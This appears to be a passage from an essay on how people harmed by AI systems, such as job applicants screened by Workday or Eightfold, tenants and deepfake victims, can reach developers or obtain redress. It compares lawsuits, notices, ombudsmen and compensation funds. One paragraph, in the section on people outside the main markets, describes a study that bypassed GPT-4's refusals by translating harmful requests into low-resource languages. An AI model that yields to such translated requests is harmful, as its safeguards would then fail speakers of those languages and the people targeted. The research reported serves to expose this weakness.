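To find out whether a complaint caused the change, the researcher also needs to look at a developer that received no complaint. Suppose two developers' models sometimes tell children that a double dose of painkiller is safe. A researcher who reports the fault to only one developer can then compare how the two models change.

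| Developer | Dangerous answers before the report | Three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the report | 3.0% | 0.5% | −2.5 points |
| Did not receive it | 2.8% | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

estimated effect = change with the report − change without it = −2.5 − (−0.8) = −1.7 points

Subtracting the second developer's improvement from the first's removes improvements that both would have made anyway. This works only if the two would otherwise have improved at the same rate and the second didn't hear about the problem. A well-publicised complaint would probably reach both, which would make the pressure look less effective than it was.

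The tests must also be large. With 1,000 answers in each of the four measurements, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points, so even this large improvement could be due to chance. With 4,000 answers in each, the margin would be about 0.9 points. A researcher could collect all 16,000 answers with a program, but Leo couldn't do it by hand.

The researcher might need only one developer if she had many faults to report. She could find 200 minor ones, report 100 chosen at random, and test all 200 again three months later. General improvements would affect both groups, so if more of the reported faults had been fixed, the reports would very likely be the reason. She could also send half of the reports through the public form and half through a security portal to see which worked better. She would have to leave out anything as dangerous as the advice to Leo's daughter, because it would be wrong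 to leave such a fault unreported for three months.

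## Who has no route to the developer?

Running thousands of test questions and sending a developer the results takes skill, money and some idea of where the fault lies. Most people harmed by AI have none of these, and some would have nowhere to send a complaint, however well documented. The obstacle differs from group to group.

| Group | What is missing |
|---|---|
| People judged by an employer, landlord, insurer or agency | They may not know that AI played a part, and they rarely learn whose model it was |
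| People targeted with an open-weight model | No company runs the copy, so nobody can close an account or withdraw the model |
| People outside the developers' main markets | They may have no regulator with power over the developer, no practical court or no form in their language |
| People who each lose a little | Nobody has enough at stake to pursue the developer |

### Workday and the applicants who can't see the software

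Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

He first had to explain why discrimination law should apply to a software vendor. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

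Judge Rita Lin has since let most of the case continue. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states and countries, because Workday allegedly broke it from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on signs such as gaps in work history. The summary of Dana's CV would have created such a gap, although she could use the claim only if she had a disability. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age bias.

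The case is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November Workday opposed a class action over race, sex, age and disability, and asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday denies discriminating, and no court has decided whether it did.

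Much of Workday's argument concerns things that applicants can't find out. To belong to the age group, a person must show that one of Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Each employer decides whether to switch those features on, and Workday says there is no evidence that the features affected the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The applicants had wanted people to pick the employers they applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would harm its customers, and Lin instead had it give an outside administrator a list of employers that used the AI features, HR Dive reported in August 2025.

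Workday also notes that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat a rejection as proof that AI was involved, but it is weak evidence that the AI made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it.

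The claim extends from the employer to the vendor, but nobody has sued a separate developer. Two companies built the three disputed features, and HiredScore, which built two of them, now belongs to Workday. The agent argument would also be hard to extend to a separate developer. Dana's employer arguably delegated some of its screening to the vendor, but it delegated nothing to OpenAI and may not know that OpenAI is involved.

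### Eightfold and the right to see a report

In January 2026 two applicants sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The 1970 act covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. If it applies, an employer must give applicants a separate notice and get their permission before obtaining a report. Before rejecting applicants because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and give them a chance to dispute mistakes.

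Erin Kistler, one of the two, has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through a link that contained "eightfold.ai/careers", which was her clue to the vendor's identity. The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), describes how Eightfold allegedly scored applicants like her:

- A language model compares the applicant's experience with the job description.
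- The software adds other features, such as overlapping skills, career progression and likeness to successful employees.
- A further model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, turns these into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point.

The complaint alleges that employers typically look only at the applicants near the top. It doesn't give Kistler's own score, and she says she had no chance to see or dispute a report.

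Eightfold replies that the Act doesn't apply to it. The company argues that it makes software employers use to analyse, for their own use, information that applicants have provided, according to MLex's summary, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The complaint alleges that Eightfold also draws on LinkedIn, GitHub and its own store of applicant data. The company has said that it does not "scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. If Eightfold only processes what applicants submit, it looks more like a maker of word processors than a credit bureau. That defence would be stronger in Dana's case, because the model used only her CV. No ruling on Eightfold's motion to dismiss appears to be public.

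The complaint describes Eightfold's language model as proprietary. If that is right, the case has reached a model's developer, but only because Eightfold, the sole defendant, trained the model itself. An identical suit against a vendor that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic could succeed without anyone contacting the developer.

### Tenants, patients and people who deal with the state

Rejected tenants have come about as close to reaching developers as job applicants have. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts tenant with a housing voucher, was denied an apartment after the screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. The building's manager told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She and others sued, and in 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation validated the score. Louis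 knew about the score because the manager mentioned it. Families suing the insurer UnitedHealth since 2023 allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing care too early. A patient who receives a refusal letter has no way to see any prediction behind it.

Most governments don't have to reveal which AI systems they use, which makes public agencies harder to question than they should be. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed the policies of 135 countries and found that only 18% had a framework requiring the government to disclose its algorithms, the weakest result among the 17 policy areas compared. It also found credible evidence in 35 countries of governments using AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights, such as mass biometric surveillance. People under this kind of surveillance are among the least likely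 to know about it, and complaining could put them in danger.

### Losses too small to sue over

Dana's case would be unattractive to a lawyer even with perfect evidence. Suppose the bad summary reduced her chance of getting a job worth $50,000 to her by one percentage point. Her expected loss would be $500, which would not pay for a day of legal work. If the same fault affected 100,000 applicants, their combined expected loss would be $50 million, but no single applicant would have a reason to act.

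Even when people affected by an AI system can join a group lawsuit, most may not. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period in dispute, so the group eligible to join the age claim could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Even if the true number were 100 million, the 15,000 who joined would be about one in 6,700. Some of the others may not have wanted to sue, but many probably never suspected that AI was involved. According to Claims Journal, experts say one possible reason for the small number of lawsuits so far is that applicants don't know employers are using AI.

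Members of a group must also have enough in common. In 2025 Lin found that they shared an injury because they were all "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". Workday now replies that hundreds of employers configured the features differently and made their own decisions. Both points have some force, and an argument like Workday's gets stronger the more a vendor lets each customer adjust its product.

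Fixed damages make small claims more attractive. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applicants can recover $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation without proving what they lost. For 100,000 applicants with one violation each, that would be $10 million to $100 million. Random omissions like Dana's don't break any comparable rule.

### Open-weight models with no operator

A man can make a fake nude image of a woman by running an open-weight model on his own computer. She may know who he is and which model he used, but the developer has no account to suspend.

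Withdrawing a model doesn't help much either. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, one of the companies behind that version, took its copy off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other sites kept offering the model.

Users can also add abilities that a developer left out of its model. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for imitating particular people, nearly all of them women. Making one takes about 20 photos of the victim. People had downloaded these add-ons nearly 15 million times, mostly from Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

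Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors. So a victim can still press websites, payment companies and the police, though not the developer. In the United States, the Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, who doesn't have to know which model produced it. Removal probably helps her more than retraining the model would, but it doesn't delete the copy on the man's computer.

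For other people, having no operator can be an advantage. If Dana's vendor used an open-weight model, the vendor could train it to keep every relevant job without asking the developer. A university could correct a model's mistakes in Swahili in the same way. Open weights remove the developer's control over good changes as well as bad ones, so a general ban on them would give up a lot for a partial remedy.

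### People outside the main markets

OpenAI has special complaint forms for Australia and Britain, but the laws behind them don't help a person in Kenya or Bolivia. That person can use the general form but has less support if OpenAI ignores the complaint.

Adams and colleagues measured how uneven this protection is. Their index, which covers November 2023 to September 2025, scores governments out of 100 on policies, civil-society involvement and wider conditions such as the rule of law.

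| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55 | 27 |
| Responsible-AI frameworks that are not binding, by policy area covered | 42% | 78% |
| Share of the 76 recorded moves towards enforceable rules | 67 | 9 |

The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 moves, so the gap partly reflects a single law that covers many countries. The index also measures the policies governments have written and begun to carry out, not whether complainants get results. Seventy countries had put their policies into practice with training courses and workshops, but only 28 had set up an independent oversight body. Adams and colleagues conclude that many governments have yet to build systems for enforcement and redress.

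Kyrgyzstan and Ethiopia are exceptions. A 2025 law in Kyrgyzstan lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law entitles people to ask for human intervention and to contest decisions made solely by a machine. Neither law gives people a way to reach a foreign developer, and an Ethiopian employer could say, like Dana's, that a recruiter made the decision.

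It can take years to establish which court will hear a case against a technology company. In 2021 gunmen killed Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, after posts on Facebook had attacked him and revealed where he lived. His son Abrham had reported the posts, and in December 2022 he sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya, arguing that its algorithm promoted hateful posts and that it employed too few moderators for Ethiopian languages. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. A Kenyan judge ruled in April 2025, more than two years after the suit began, that the case could go ahead. Someone suing OpenAI from Nairobi could expect the same argument about jurisdiction, although Facebook's ranking system is not a general-purpose model.

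Language adds another obstacle because some faults don't appear in English. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by translating each one into several languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. In English it complied with less than 1%. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models are probably better. Speakers of those languages are still the people best placed to notice such a fault, but they have to describe it to staff who may not understand the original answer. Adams and colleagues found that 47 of the 135 countries had a framework on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, but few required developers to adapt their systems to local conditions.

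### Notices that name the model

The proposal that requires the least work is to tell people which company's model helped to judge them. One more line in Dana's rejection email would tell her that AI was involved and which company to contact. The vendor would have to keep the company's name up to date and record the model version, which it needs to do anyway to investigate faults.

Existing laws only partly solve this problem. California's law on investigative reports requires employers to give applicants the name and contact details of the company that compiled the report. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that New York City has begun to enforce its notice rule for hiring tools more strictly, issuing its first real fines since January 2026. A bill that California's legislature passed in August would give workers fired or disciplined with the help of AI a notice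 of the data used and a way to reach a human reviewer. None of these notices has to identify the developer of a model that the vendor rents.

The best objection to a notice naming the model is that the name is useless without someone who will answer. People already ignore long privacy notices, and 500 rejected applicants who learn that a vendor used Claude can't tell whether Claude made a mistake. A notice would work better if it came with the summary. Even without the summary, it would help journalists, researchers and lawyers connect cases that now look unrelated.

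### A duty to pass complaints upward

Dana's employer could pass her complaint to the vendor with the CV and the summary attached, and the vendor could add its hidden instructions and send everything to the developer. If the law required them to do this, someone would have to listen to her, and the developer's staff would get the material they need to reproduce the fault.

American hospitals have a duty of this kind for medical devices. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. In the EU, the AI Act will require employers to tell the provider of a high-risk hiring system about serious incidents, but that provider is normally the vendor rather than the model's developer.

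This would take staff time and reduce privacy somewhat, since more companies would see Dana's CV. The harder problem is that the employer would be creating evidence against itself, as it does when it tests its own software. Congress dealt with this for hospitals by generally keeping their reports out of private lawsuits, but hospitals still under-report. When the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after infections linked to contaminated devices, it found failures at most of them. A similar rule for hiring could get more faults repaired, but it would take evidence away from applicants who want compensation. That would be fair only if applicants could still obtain the underlying CVs and summaries.

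### Collective complaints and an ombudsman

An organisation can complain on behalf of people who each have too little at stake to complain alone. In Britain, approved consumer groups can send a regulator a "super-complaint" about a whole market, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days. EU law lets approved groups sue for many consumers at once, including over breaches of the AI Act. But a job applicant isn't normally a consumer, so Dana would need a trade union or an equality body with similar powers.

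The group has to pay for investigators and lawyers, and it needs evidence of a pattern, which pooled reports could supply. Businesses object that campaigners may pursue the cases that bring publicity and donations, and that the threat of a huge claim can force a company to settle even when the claim is weak. A complaint to a regulator carries less of that risk than a lawsuit for damages, because the regulator can reject the complaint.

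An ombudsman investigates individual complaints for free. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles roughly 300,000 complaints a year and charges the firms. If the customer accepts its decision, the firm must comply. An AI ombudsman with the power to demand records could ask the employer for Dana's summary, the vendor for its instructions and the developer for the model version, and Dana wouldn't need to know any of their names.

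Meta has tried something narrower with its Oversight Board, which it funded through a $130 million trust. The board can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts but can only recommend policy changes. An AI ombudsman would probably have the same weakness. It could order a new review of Dana's application much more easily than it could order a developer to retrain a model, because retraining affects millions of people outside the case. A national ombudsman would also struggle to enforce its decisions against a developer with no office or assets in the country.

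### Compensation without a culprit

A compensation fund could help people who will never identify a developer, including those targeted with open-weight models. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988. The fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and it has awarded more than $5 billion. Claimants don't have to prove that a manufacturer was careless. For listed injuries that appear within a set time, they also don't have to prove that the vaccine caused the injury.

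Nobody seems to have set up a comparable fund for AI injuries. A levy on developers' revenue could pay for it, but there is no accepted list of injuries that AI causes, and a fake image doesn't come with a record of how it was made. Some claims would be false, and checking them would cost money. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers at the same rate, so it would give neither a reason to improve. The fund could charge more to developers whose models caused more claims, but it would then have to identify the model behind each claim, which many victims can't do. A fund makes most sense as a supplement to other routes, for a few severe and recognisable harms such as sexual deepfakes.

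### Asking the public before anyone complains

Before a model harms anyone, developers can also ask people how it should behave. Participants don't need to know that a model has affected them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested this in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

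About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test that uses ambiguous questions to check whether a model relies on stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was largest for disability and physical appearance.

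This is unusually good evidence that public input can change a model, because the two versions differed mainly in their constitutions. The publicly informed version was a research model that Anthropic did not put on sale, but the company did add a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024. That is a modest result for 38,000 votes, but the principle reached every product built on those models.

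In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of involving the public. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their choices with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed and turned down other suggestions. It reported the changes to the written policy but did not report a measured change in any model's answers.

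Consulting 1,000 people costs very little compared with training a model. But the developer chooses the questions, decides how to combine the answers and can ignore the result. Majorities may also overlook harm to a small group, although the disability principle shows that they don't always. And a consultation works only for problems that people can imagine beforehand. Few people would have thought to propose a rule against leaving three years at a depot out of a CV.
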